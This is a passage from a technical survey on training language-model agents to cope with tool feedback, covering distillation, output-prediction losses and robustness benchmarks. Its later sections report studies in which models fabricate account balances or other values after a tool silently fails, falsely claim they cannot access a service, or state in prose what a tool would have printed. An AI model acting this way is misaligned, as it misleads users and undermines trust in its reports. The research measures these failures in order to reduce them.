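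This agrees with the claim in *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) that supervised fine-tuning generalises poorly to unfamiliar or complex tool use. Still, 300 tasks in one format are narrow training for a small model, and a larger set of demonstrations in several formats might harm generalisation less.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Demonstrations also leave a small model exposed to the distribution shift described in the first section. On-policy distillation reduces it by training the model on its own trajectories. A student model writes the trajectory, and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The student then minimises

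$$\sum_t \big(\ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t \mid o_{<t})\big)$$

over the tokens it wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the difference is 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the difference is −0.59, and training makes it more likely. Unlike under GRPO, each token therefore gets its own signal.

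The method relies on the teacher's guidance being good in contexts that the student generated. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that tool errors make this guidance less reliable. In 800 sampled trajectories, the gap between student and teacher widened gradually in text-only reasoning but sharply after faulty tool calls. The teacher's entropy also rose and became more variable in the later turns of trajectories with errors. In one such trajectory, a timeout followed by a `NameError` raised the teacher's mean entropy from 0.85 to 2.14 in three turns.

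Zhong and colleagues offer two propositions to explain this. The first says that the gap between the models' predictions grows slightly per turn in ordinary text, but at least in proportion to the length of the tool output after an erroneous call, and faster still after several errors in a row. The proof does not establish this, because it derives an upper bound on how much an output can shift a model's predictions and then uses it as a lower bound. It also measures how far each model's predictions move rather than the gap between them, which might not grow if both move in the same direction.

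The second proposition concerns text that the teacher finds very unlikely. Let $s$ be the share of the student's probability on tokens to which the teacher gives at least probability $b$. When $s$ is small, the average squared loss per token is at least about

$$(1-s)\,\ln^2(1/b)$$

for a confident student. With $s = 0.1$ and $b = 0.001$, this is about 43, so a few such turns could dominate an update. Zhong and colleagues conclude that noise then drowns out the signal, but their proof holds the average gradient fixed, and it may also grow as the models move apart. The measured trajectories are better support for their method than the propositions are.

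### Weighting each turn by its divergence

SOD keeps the teacher's signal but changes its weight from turn to turn. With turns numbered from 1, the divergence score is the average absolute difference in log-probability over the $n_k$ tokens of turn $k$:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t \in \text{turn } k} \big|\ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o_t \mid o_{<t})\big|$$

The first turn has a weight of 1. For later turns, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight is

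$$w_k = \min\Big(\prod_{u=1}^{k-1}\frac{d_u}{d_{u+1}},\; 1.2\Big) = \min\Big(\frac{d_1}{d_k},\; 1.2\Big)$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so a turn's weight depends only on its own divergence and that of the first turn.

One recorded trajectory illustrates the rule. The student had to evaluate a polynomial and tried to find its roots with the Python library NumPy, but a fault in the environment prevented the sandbox from starting the library. The student kept retrying nearly the same code.

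| Turn | What the student does | $d_k$ | $w_k$ | $w_k d_k$ | Teacher's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans the solution and calls NumPy | 0.218 | 1.00 | 0.218 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Reads the error and tries NumPy again | 0.305 | 0.71 | 0.218 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Reads the same error and tries a third time | 0.476 | 0.46 | 0.218 | 1.23 |

The second weight is $0.218/0.305 \approx 0.71$. The third is the second weight multiplied by $0.305/0.476$, or about 0.46. Two turns later, the divergence was 1.284 and the weight was 0.17. The student had guessed 15, but the correct answer was 1536.

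In another trajectory, the student made three indentation errors and then rewrote its script from scratch. The weight fell to 0.41 during the errors and was back at the cap of 1.2 by the final answer, so the teacher's guidance on the successful turns counted in full.

The product $w_k d_k$ is the same in every row of the table, so the rule holds the average strength of the teacher's signal at its first-turn level rather than switching the teacher off after an error. This limits the damage from a huge divergence, but it makes the weights depend on how much the student and teacher disagree in the first turn. If they already disagree strongly there, an equally large disagreement after a tool error gets full weight.

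### Results with very small students

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a Python interpreter. The cold start used real trajectories, prepared as in the earlier comparison with stitched data. The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a set of graduate-level science questions and a programming benchmark. The teacher averaged 61.59%.

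| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.16 | 17.10 |
| Cold start | 8.97 | 25.91 |
| Cold start, then GRPO | 11.32 | 25.39 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with plain distillation | 20.04 | 36.27 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with SOD | 24.22 | 42.98 |

The cold start helped the larger student but made the smaller one worse, so even real trajectories don't help every model. GRPO improved neither student much. During its runs, entropy fell, output became repetitive, and the models eventually stopped using tools over multiple steps. Distillation produced the largest gain, and SOD's weighting added another 4 to 7 points.

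Variants of the 1.7-billion-parameter run help to explain the gain. Weighting every turn equally scored 34.70%, while dropping the teacher's supervision in every turn after the first tool error scored 31.85%. Dropping it should have helped if supervision after an error were mostly misleading, so that supervision seems to be useful on average but to need a limit on its strength. The equal-weight variant appears to be the same method as plain distillation in the table, which scored 36.27%. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but SOD's lead is larger.

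Under plain distillation, the smaller student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with the 4-billion-parameter one, but SOD improved with the larger teacher. All of these results come from one model family and one kind of tool.

### What a large gap means

Other studies of multi-turn distillation differ on how the gap between teacher and student changes over a trajectory. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the teacher's perplexity on the student's text grows steadily from turn to turn, even after longer training. To address this, its method has the teacher write some of the turns early in training. *ATOD* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in ALFWorld, where the log-probability gap was larger in early turns than in late ones.

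Both can be right, because one measure is the teacher's perplexity and the other is the gap between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher's average negative log-likelihood rises from 1 to 2 while the student's rises from 0.5 to 1.8. The teacher's perplexity rises from 2.7 to 7.4, but the average gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. Late in a bad trajectory, the gap may be small because both models predict poorly. SOD would still raise the weight, because it uses a small gap as a sign of reliable guidance.

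In *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large gap between teacher and student marks a turn where the teacher can help. They used the science simulation ScienceWorld and WebShop, not a code interpreter. At states that a 1.7-billion-parameter student had reached, they ran the student's action in one branch and a 32-billion-parameter teacher's action in the other. The same frozen student then finished the task in both branches.

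Among the fifth of decisions with the largest gaps, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, the choice still changed the outcome in 7.6% of cases. Gap size is therefore a poor guide to the value of the teacher's advice, whether a method uses it to strengthen or weaken supervision.

The method starts from nearly the same weights as SOD, then tests one turn per trajectory in this way and raises that turn's weight if the teacher's action rescued the student. On WebShop, it succeeded in 45.7% of tasks, compared with 28.0% for plain distillation and 38.7% for the best competing method. The extra branches make training require more computation, and the trainer must be able to restore the environment to an earlier state.

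Other methods change the kind of help the teacher gives. *UOPD* (2026) uses the teacher's uncertainty about the student's proposed action to decide when to intervene. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that token-by-token corrections on a wrong trajectory never form a complete repair. In the NumPy example, the teacher could make a fourth identical call less likely, but the student would still not have seen a solution that works without the library.

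A complete repair may not be enough if the student can't finish the task afterwards. In about a fifth of the large-gap decisions that Zhang and colleagues examined, the teacher often finished the task after its own action, while the student rarely succeeded from the same point.

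## Making tool feedback familiar to the model

Demonstrations and teachers change how a model responds to tool feedback. A trainer can also make the feedback more familiar to the model, either by changing its form or by teaching the model to predict it.

### Labels and fixed wording

The simplest changes are to the format. Xue and colleagues leave out chat templates, halt the model after each code block, and put the plain words "Code Execution Result:" in front of each output. They also add a `final_answer` function to every code block, so a script can submit the answer to an easy problem in the first turn without the model having to read any feedback. It is unclear how much these choices contribute, because the ablations described earlier compare only filters.

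Fixed wording in tool feedback probably doesn't cause lasting trouble, since a model can learn it quickly. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents whose software adds a stock warning when it can't parse a command. When the model trained on these warnings, their average negative log-likelihood fell from about 5.6 to under 0.05 within 60 steps, which raises a typical token's probability from about 0.4% to above 95%.

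Restricting what the tool may return has a larger measured effect, judging by Microsoft's small experiment with constrained outputs.

### Tools simulated by another model

*Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tools with language models. For each question, one model invents suitable tools and specifies their input and output formats. Another model reasons and calls the tools. A simulator writes what each tool returns, from memory and without access to the reference answer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 of the resulting trajectories, all with a correct answer, no validation errors and 2 to 12 tool calls, and then trained it with GRPO.

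They argue that simulation eliminates the drift that external tools cause, but their evidence doesn't test this because it compares training with and without the simulated tools, rather than with simulated and real outputs. The gradient was less steady without the simulated tools. The simulated text also comes from outside the policy, although it is probably closer to ordinary prose than a traceback is.

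The table shows exact-match scores in percent for the base model on four sets of questions that require several facts. ZeroSearch is an earlier method that trains with a simulated search engine.

| Method | Tools at test time | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Real | 31.2 | 18.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 | 29.3 |
| ZeroSearch | Real | 32.0 | 18.0 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
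| Wang and colleagues | Simulated | 33.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 29.4 |

The averages are equal only because of Bamboogle, which has just 125 questions. Without it, the model with simulated tools averages 25.8% and Search-R1 28.9%. The gap is largest on MuSiQue, perhaps because its questions depend on facts that the simulator can't supply from memory.

Checking the format of the simulated outputs seems to help. Without the checks after each call, the HotpotQA score fell to 30.8%, and the rate of inconsistent answers rose from 4.3% to 12.1%.

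The model was also tested with simulated tools, so we can't tell from its scores whether the skill transfers to real ones, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge a possible "reality gap". ZeroSearch is better evidence of transfer, at least for search, because according to Wang and colleagues' comparison it uses real search at test time and matches Search-R1.

A code interpreter is harder to simulate. The simulator is prompted to execute the code's logic and return realistic output, but it is itself a language model and may get long calculations wrong, so a policy could learn from plausible but incorrect numbers. The filter also removes every trajectory with a validation error, so the fine-tuning data lacks much of the feedback that is most likely to be unfamiliar. Simulation may stabilize training only by delaying the model's exposure to unfamiliar text until the real tool is connected.

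### Adding a prediction loss to GRPO

The opposite approach keeps the real tool and trains the model on what it returns. ECHO, from May 2026, adds a term to the GRPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O'} \ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t})$$

Here $O$ is the set of feedback tokens in the trajectory, $O'$ is the part of it that the model must predict, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. Training on this term makes the true output more probable whatever the reward. If feedback tokens were instead left unmasked in the reinforcement-learning loss, a failed attempt would make the true output less probable. Jin and colleagues found that masking worked better than an unmasked loss of that kind, so their comparison has little bearing on ECHO.

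The extra term adds almost no computation, because the trainer already computes the probabilities in the same pass. It also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. This was probably common with Qwen3-8B, because often fewer than 15% of its attempts succeeded.

Shrivastava and colleagues left the stock warnings out of $O'$ because the model memorised them so quickly that they soon gave no useful gradient. Real terminal output stayed partly unpredictable throughout training, since not every file name or byte count can be guessed.

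They tried seven values of the prediction loss's weight, $\lambda$, between 0.001 and 0.2, and those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. With smaller weights, the model didn't reliably get better at prediction. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 runs could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless. The prediction loss takes the commands as given, so it doesn't directly reward commands with predictable output, and the collapse probably came through the parameters that the two losses share. The main text gives a weight of 0.05 for all reported experiments, but the appendix lists 0.02 for the model that had a cold start.

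The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. The held-out tasks resemble the training tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much harder.

| Starting model | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, ECHO | Terminal-Bench, GRPO | Terminal-Bench, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B after a cold start | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

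Each model attempted Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks five times, so the near-doubling for Qwen3-8B is a rise from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts. With a standard error of about 1.5 points per score, that rise could be due to chance, though the gain for the 14-billion-parameter model probably isn't. The gains on the held-out tasks are more reliable.

ECHO also made terminal output more probable under the model, including output that the model's own attempts had not produced. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this on 2,168 trajectories from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-8B, ECHO cut the negative log-likelihood per token of terminal output from 0.29 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on a less familiar set. GRPO alone barely changed it.

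In a further experiment, the best 8-billion-parameter ECHO model was trained for 100 steps on prediction alone, without the reward. At the best checkpoint, success had risen by 10.0 points, from about 11%, on a set of Python-scripting tasks and by 5.2 points on another unfamiliar set, but had fallen by 3.9 points on a third. Training on these sets used only trajectories in which every tool call was valid, because on harder tasks the model otherwise tended to learn to predict its own failures. This filter excluded some of the strangest feedback.

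### Choosing which tokens to predict

The usual log loss works hardest on tokens that nobody could guess, because the gradient on the true token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. Lu and colleagues, who found that most of WebShop's least probable tokens were noise, replace it with a clipped loss. For an output of $L$ tokens it is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[p_i \le \rho]\,(1-p_i)$$

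The threshold $\rho$ drops tokens that the model already predicts confidently. For the rest, the gradient has size $p(1-p)$. The "JR" in the product code mentioned earlier has a probability of about $10^{-12}$, so its gradient would be nearly 1 under the log loss and about $10^{-12}$ under this one.

The drawback is that the clipped loss treats unpredictable tokens the same as tokens that are merely new to the model. If an unexpected traceback begins with a token of probability 0.001, the gradient on it is also about 0.001, so the model learns slowly from the feedback it least expects. This tradeoff seems good in a shopping environment where hardly any of the improbable tokens matter, but it may be worse with an interpreter.

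Lu and colleagues also restrict prediction to the outputs that follow the model's least certain actions, and they set the weight separately for each group of attempts:

$$\lambda_g = \max\Big(0,\;1 - \frac{\text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{maximum reward}}\Big)$$

A group with one success in four gets a weight of 0.75, and a group with no successes gets a weight of 1. Prediction therefore has the most weight when every attempt fails and GRPO contributes nothing.

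With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method raised the success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3 to 4 points on each benchmark. On question answering with a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 43.9% to 44.8%.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, select the text by its use to the next turn instead. Their method, DGS-WM, splits a search result into sentences, or a shop page into blocks such as product cards. For each piece $c$ it computes how probable the model's actual next response $u$ would have been if that piece had been the whole output:

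$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|u|}\ln \pi(u \mid h, a, c)$$

where $h$ is the history and $a$ the tool call. The model then learns to predict only the pieces that score more than half a standard deviation above the mean. If four sentences score −1.2, −1.1, −1.3 and −0.4, the threshold is about −0.82 and only the last one survives. Text that the model already predicts well gets less weight.

The table compares this with GRPO alone and with ECHO, which predicts the whole output. Scores are in percent. "Multi-hop" questions need several facts to answer.

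| Model and test | GRPO | With ECHO | With DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single-hop | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, multi-hop | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, single-hop | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, multi-hop | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Ran and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and training algorithm on the two kinds of question, which gives 16 average scores. ECHO scored below reinforcement learning alone on seven of them, all with models under 2 billion parameters. Small models may lack the capacity to learn both objectives, as Shrivastava and colleagues also suggest. However, the largest drop was only 1.2 points, and five Bamboogle questions account for 1 point of that.

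This selection rule relies on whatever the model wrote next, right or wrong, so if the model misreads a traceback, the rule favours the line that best supports the misreading. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation, not causation.

### Predicting outputs before reinforcement learning

*Don't Mask the Environment*, from September 2026, moves the prediction of tool outputs to the cold start. Its method, ActObs, fine-tunes the model on both the demonstrated turns and the tool outputs, weighting every token equally, and then runs GRPO with tool outputs masked as usual. The data were 50,000 command-line trajectories generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 45% of the tokens were terminal output.

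The table shows results after GRPO, in percent. The Terminal-Bench columns give the chance of success in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. The last column gives results on a code-editing test in six programming languages, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Cold start | Terminal-Bench, 1 attempt | Terminal-Bench, 16 attempts | Code editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Outputs masked | 5.6 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
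| Qwen3-4B | ActObs | 7.2 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outputs masked | 12.3 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | ActObs | 11.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 |

The smaller model improved throughout. The larger one solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks on average in a single attempt but more over sixteen, apparently because it kept trying a wider range of arguments, flags and paths. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.3 for sixteen, and they include only random variation between attempts, not variation between training runs.

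Several control runs changed what the 8-billion-parameter model had to predict. The table shows Terminal-Bench success after fine-tuning and before GRPO.

| Fine-tuning | 1 attempt | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's turns only | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Turns and true outputs (ActObs) | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| Turns and outputs from other trajectories | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Turns and unrelated production logs | 7.9 | 16.9 |
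| Outputs only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Turns only, then outputs only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The study concludes from the swapped outputs that correct pairing matters. But unrelated logs did no worse than the true outputs, so a simpler reading is that plausible but false outputs mislead the model, while obviously irrelevant ones do little harm. The results listed for this model include no GRPO run from either control, and GRPO is the stage where the benefit of ActObs appears, so predicting any varied text might also have helped.

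The same study also independently tested ECHO. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter model with outputs masked, ECHO scored lower than plain GRPO on one attempt (9.6% against 12.3%) but higher over sixteen (25.8% against 23.6%). In the original experiments, too, the model with a cold start gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench. A prediction loss may add little to single-attempt success on hard tasks once a model has learned from good demonstrations.

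### Task success and robustness

These studies measured task success and, in some cases, how well the model predicts ordinary tool outputs. None measured how well a model handles outputs unlike those in its training. The code-editing test comes closest because its feedback differs from that of the training tasks, but the tasks also differ, and a higher score may come from better edits rather than better handling of unfamiliar feedback.

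Timeout rates are slightly more informative, because an agent that handles errors badly tends to keep retrying. On Terminal-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter ECHO model ran out of time in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 19.8% for its GRPO counterpart. At 14 billion parameters, the ECHO model timed out slightly more often than the GRPO model (43.1% versus 40.7%). A direct test would give trained GRPO and ECHO models the same partial trajectory, ending in an error message in a format new to both, and compare what they do next.

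### Whether prediction teaches invention

Verma (2026) makes the strongest case for masking in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about failed training runs. Verma argues that fine-tuning on tool outputs teaches a model to "hallucinate the environment". Such a model writes the web page or confirmation screen it expects instead of calling the tool. Nobody notices because the loss keeps falling smoothly. Verma calls the mask non-negotiable but gives no experiment comparing models trained with and without it.

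The book also describes how a mask can fail silently. With Qwen3.5's standard chat template, a widely used training library may find no tokens that belong to the model, so the run trains on nothing while the loss still looks plausible. Checking that the mask includes at least one token catches this, and comparisons of masked and unmasked training need the same check.

Learning to predict a tool's output differs from learning to write that output in place of a tool call. In a training trajectory, the output comes after the model's turn ends, and ECHO and ActObs still train the model to write the call and stop. Software that halts generation at the call also prevents an invented output from entering the context as if it were real. Neither safeguard helps if the model skips the call and states in prose what a script would have printed.

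Some results fit Verma's warning. Training on tool outputs alone left the 8-billion-parameter model unable to solve any task, even when it had first learned from demonstrations, and weighting prediction too heavily ruined ECHO runs. These results show that training a model to predict tool outputs can interfere with its ability to act, though the reports don't mention whether the models invented outputs.

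The evidence suggests that training on tool outputs at moderate weights doesn't make a model habitually invent them. ActObs gives outputs and turns equal weight, yet it lowered the larger model's single-attempt score by only 1.3 points and helped the smaller model. A model that habitually made up outputs should have done far worse, because the tests inspect real files and an invented result can't pass them.

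Success rates could still miss many made-up tool outputs, because even the better of these models fail almost nine in ten Terminal-Bench attempts, and making up an output in a failed attempt doesn't change the score. Counting the made-up outputs would settle the matter. An experimenter could switch off the halting rule, let models trained with and without the mask keep writing after their tool calls, and record how often each model makes up the output. Comparing the results each model states in prose with what its tools returned would catch the skipped calls.

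## What trained models do with faulty tool outputs

Tool output can be misleading even when its text is ordinary, as when a tool returns last month's account balance with the status "ok". A model can finish training without collapse and still rely on such output, because the error is in the content of the feedback and need not involve improbable tokens.

In 2024, *Tools Fail*, by Sun and colleagues, gave models a calculator that returned wrong answers without warning. Later tests show that trained models can err by accepting a bad value, making up a missing one, doubting a good one, or letting the output replace their own reasoning.

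### Accepting a bad value

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) interfered with tool calls at four points and measured how often seven models still completed the task. Each task needs one call to a simulated tool with a known correct output. In one task, the user wants metro directions from a hotel to an expo, and the correct output is a 9-kilometre route that takes 22 minutes. They could give the route tool an obscure name, make the request vague, alter the returned record, or simulate a fault such as a timeout. Each change had light, medium and heavy versions, which together with the unaltered tasks gave 15,456 instances.

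The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the three strengths.

| Model | Nothing altered | Tool names and descriptions | User's request | Tool output | Runtime faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 51.2 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 50.3 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100.0 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
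| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 63.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 64.8 |
| Average | 97.9 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 45.5 | 68.8 |

Altering the tool's output hurt every model most. The scoring program traced only 0.3% of these failures to an earlier mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, so nearly all of them arose when the model read the output. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score exaggerates the effect, because it completed only 75% of the tasks in this part of the benchmark even with intact outputs.)

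Missing information did far more harm than misleading information. The models succeeded only 14.2% of the time when the experimenters removed fields or cut the record short. The success rate works out at about 61% when they inserted stale or wrong values, or put rival candidates next to the right one.

Some of the tasks with missing information had no recoverable answer, though. A human annotator examined 60 of them and could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and 7 of 20 heavy ones. In the other heavy cases, the best response is to say that the information is missing, but the benchmark would count that as a failure, as it would an invented answer. Failures on the light cases are therefore better evidence of a real weakness in the models. In 25 of the 48 light cases, none of the seven models solved the task.

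Two faults together were usually worse than either alone. With heavy alterations at two points, the models completed 20.0% of tasks, compared with 29.2% for the more harmful of the two alterations alone. The worst pairs combined rival candidates in the output with either confusingly similar tools or a self-contradictory request.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on longer tasks. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks in which agents serve simulated customers, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and from two sets of questions that require searching. A language model rewrote either the tool's replies or the user's messages, using instructions tuned to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the model settings listed in the paper, which include some models with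 thinking both on and off.

| Tasks | No noise | Noisy tool | Noisy user |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64 | 42 | 56 |
| VitaBench | 41 | 32 | 33 |
| Search questions | 36 | 29 | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues report that noise lowers scores by an average of 20.8%, apparently relative to the score without noise. They conclude that agents are more sensitive to noisy tools than to noisy users, though the difference is clear on τ²-bench and small on VitaBench.

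They also found that noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or end. Their explanation is that by the middle, a model has built up enough context to make firm decisions, so it treats the bad information as reliable.

The scores don't consistently support their conclusion that thinking models are generally less robust. They argue that these models build elaborate arguments to explain the noise instead of discarding it, which may happen in individual cases. On τ²-bench, a noisy tool lowered the thinking models' scores by 31% on average and the other models' by 38%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 22% with thinking on and 32% with it off. The thinking models lost more only on the search questions, at 22% against 18%.

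The same study measured entropy in 50 trajectories. Without noise, entropy declined as the task went on, but with a noisy tool it stayed relatively high from the middle onwards. The drift hypothesis predicts something similar, but contradictory or missing information also justifies uncertainty, even if the wording is familiar.

### Making up a missing value

Benchmarks that score only task completion treat an honest "the lookup failed" and an invented number alike. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its benchmark has 1,024 items covering eight types of tool failure and 16 made-up internal systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each item requires an exact value that the model can get only from the tool. The software forces a tool call, and every call returns the same unusable reply, so retrying doesn't help.

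Another model then sorts the response into one of four categories. Suppose the user asked for an account balance and the tool returned `#Zx!!`.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so I can't give you the balance |
| Unfaithful refusal | I am not able to access account balances |
| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted |
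| Fabrication | The current balance is $4,182.30 (or: The current balance is #Zx!!) |

The second response is false because the tool is for looking up balances. The dishonest rate is $(N_F+N_U)/N$, where $N_F$ is the number of fabrications, $N_U$ is the number of unfaithful refusals, and $N$ is the total number of responses. The main results use 688 of the items. In the other 336, the question asked for something outside the tool's described purpose, so a refusal on those grounds would have been truthful.

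The table shows the dishonest rate, in percent, of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model, with 86 items for each type of failure. The neutral prompt has no instruction about tool output, while the deployment prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returns. The last column uses the standard prompt of smolagents, a software framework for building agents.

| What the tool returns | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt | smolagents prompt |
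|---|---|---|---|
| Status "error", server fault | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Status "error", timeout | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2 | 45.3 | 31.4 |
| Status "ok", garbled value | 16.3 | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 7.0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 11.6 | 14.0 | 4.7 |
| Status "ok", no data | 5.8 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
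| Status "ok", reply cut off before the value | 8.1 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

With the deployment prompt, none of the model's 172 responses after an explicit error were dishonest, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could still be a percent or so. The 45.3% rate is for the worst type of failure. The average was 18.8% across the six types with the status "ok" and 14.1% across all eight types.

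These rates count both repeated placeholders and invented numbers as fabrications. The high rate for redacted values may therefore overstate the danger to users, since a reply of "Your hemoglobin value is [REDACTED]" would fool hardly anyone, whereas an outdated or invented value could lead to a bad decision.

The order of the rows also suggests that surprising text is not the main problem. The string `#Zx!!` is presumably far less predictable than the common placeholder "[REDACTED]", yet the placeholder led to about twice as many dishonest responses under the deployment prompt. Nobody measured token probabilities, so this comparison is only suggestive.

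### Why an announced error is easier to report

When a tool returns the status "error", the model only has to report the failure already stated in its context. When the status is "ok" but the value is unusable, the model has to detect that the value doesn't answer the question and then contradict the status. Training probably makes this harder too, since a successful tool reply in the training data is usually followed by an answer.

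Small lapses at both steps could explain the result. If a model noticed the problem 90% of the time and reported 90% of the problems it noticed, it would be honest in 81% of cases, which is about the rate for the six failures marked "ok".

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated runtime faults. The models correctly judged whether a call was worth retrying in 94.9% of cases and named the right type of failure in 91.7%, but gave the correct final result in only 73.8%. Explicit, severe failures were sometimes easier to classify than a mixture of stale and partial results.

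Wang and colleagues found that failed calls did the most damage of all the kinds of tool noise they tried, cutting the average score to 0.31, while incomplete or redundant replies did much less. This only appears to contradict the previous finding, because their benchmark scores task success. An explicit error makes it easy for a model to be honest about the failure, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

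In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) also measured how failed calls affect task success. Their agent fills gaps in a 35-slot timetable, using tools to look up courses and check the rules. In one test, the software rejected tool calls at random, with a probability of 10% or 30%, to imitate network trouble. They ran this test only on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which scored 81.5% on the course timetables without rejections. Its scores fell noticeably at the lower rate and further at the higher one, but the paper gives no overall figure for the drop. Scores fell most on timetables with more gaps, or with more options that look valid but break an overall rule. The number of calls may be one reason. The model averaged 156 steps per task across the whole benchmark, so at one call per step, a 10% rejection rate would mean about 16 failures in a typical attempt.

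If explicit errors are easier for models to report, developers could make other failures explicit. Software between the tool and the model could replace an empty field or a "[REDACTED]" with the status "error". Sethi and colleagues predict that this would reduce dishonesty without any change to the model, but they leave testing it to future work. The software would also have to recognise bad values. It could easily catch a null, but it would need a timestamp to detect an out-of-date balance.

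### Prompts and agent frameworks

The deployment prompt in these experiments told the model to rely on the tool's value. This prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's dishonest rate from 10.2% to 14.1%, but a more strongly worded version did not raise it further (12.1%). Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, also fabricated more under the deployment prompt, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

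Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for when a tool fails. In tests of three of these prompts, the dishonest rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's, which has the firmest requirement for a final answer, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex rates come from a simpler test in which the model responded once to a recorded tool call, so they aren't directly comparable with the smolagents rate.

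The researchers then tried three changes to their own prompt.

| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10 |
| Add an instruction to check the tool's output | 6.54 |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its output | 4.51 |
| Add a required status line, OK or FAILED, before the answer | 0.87 |

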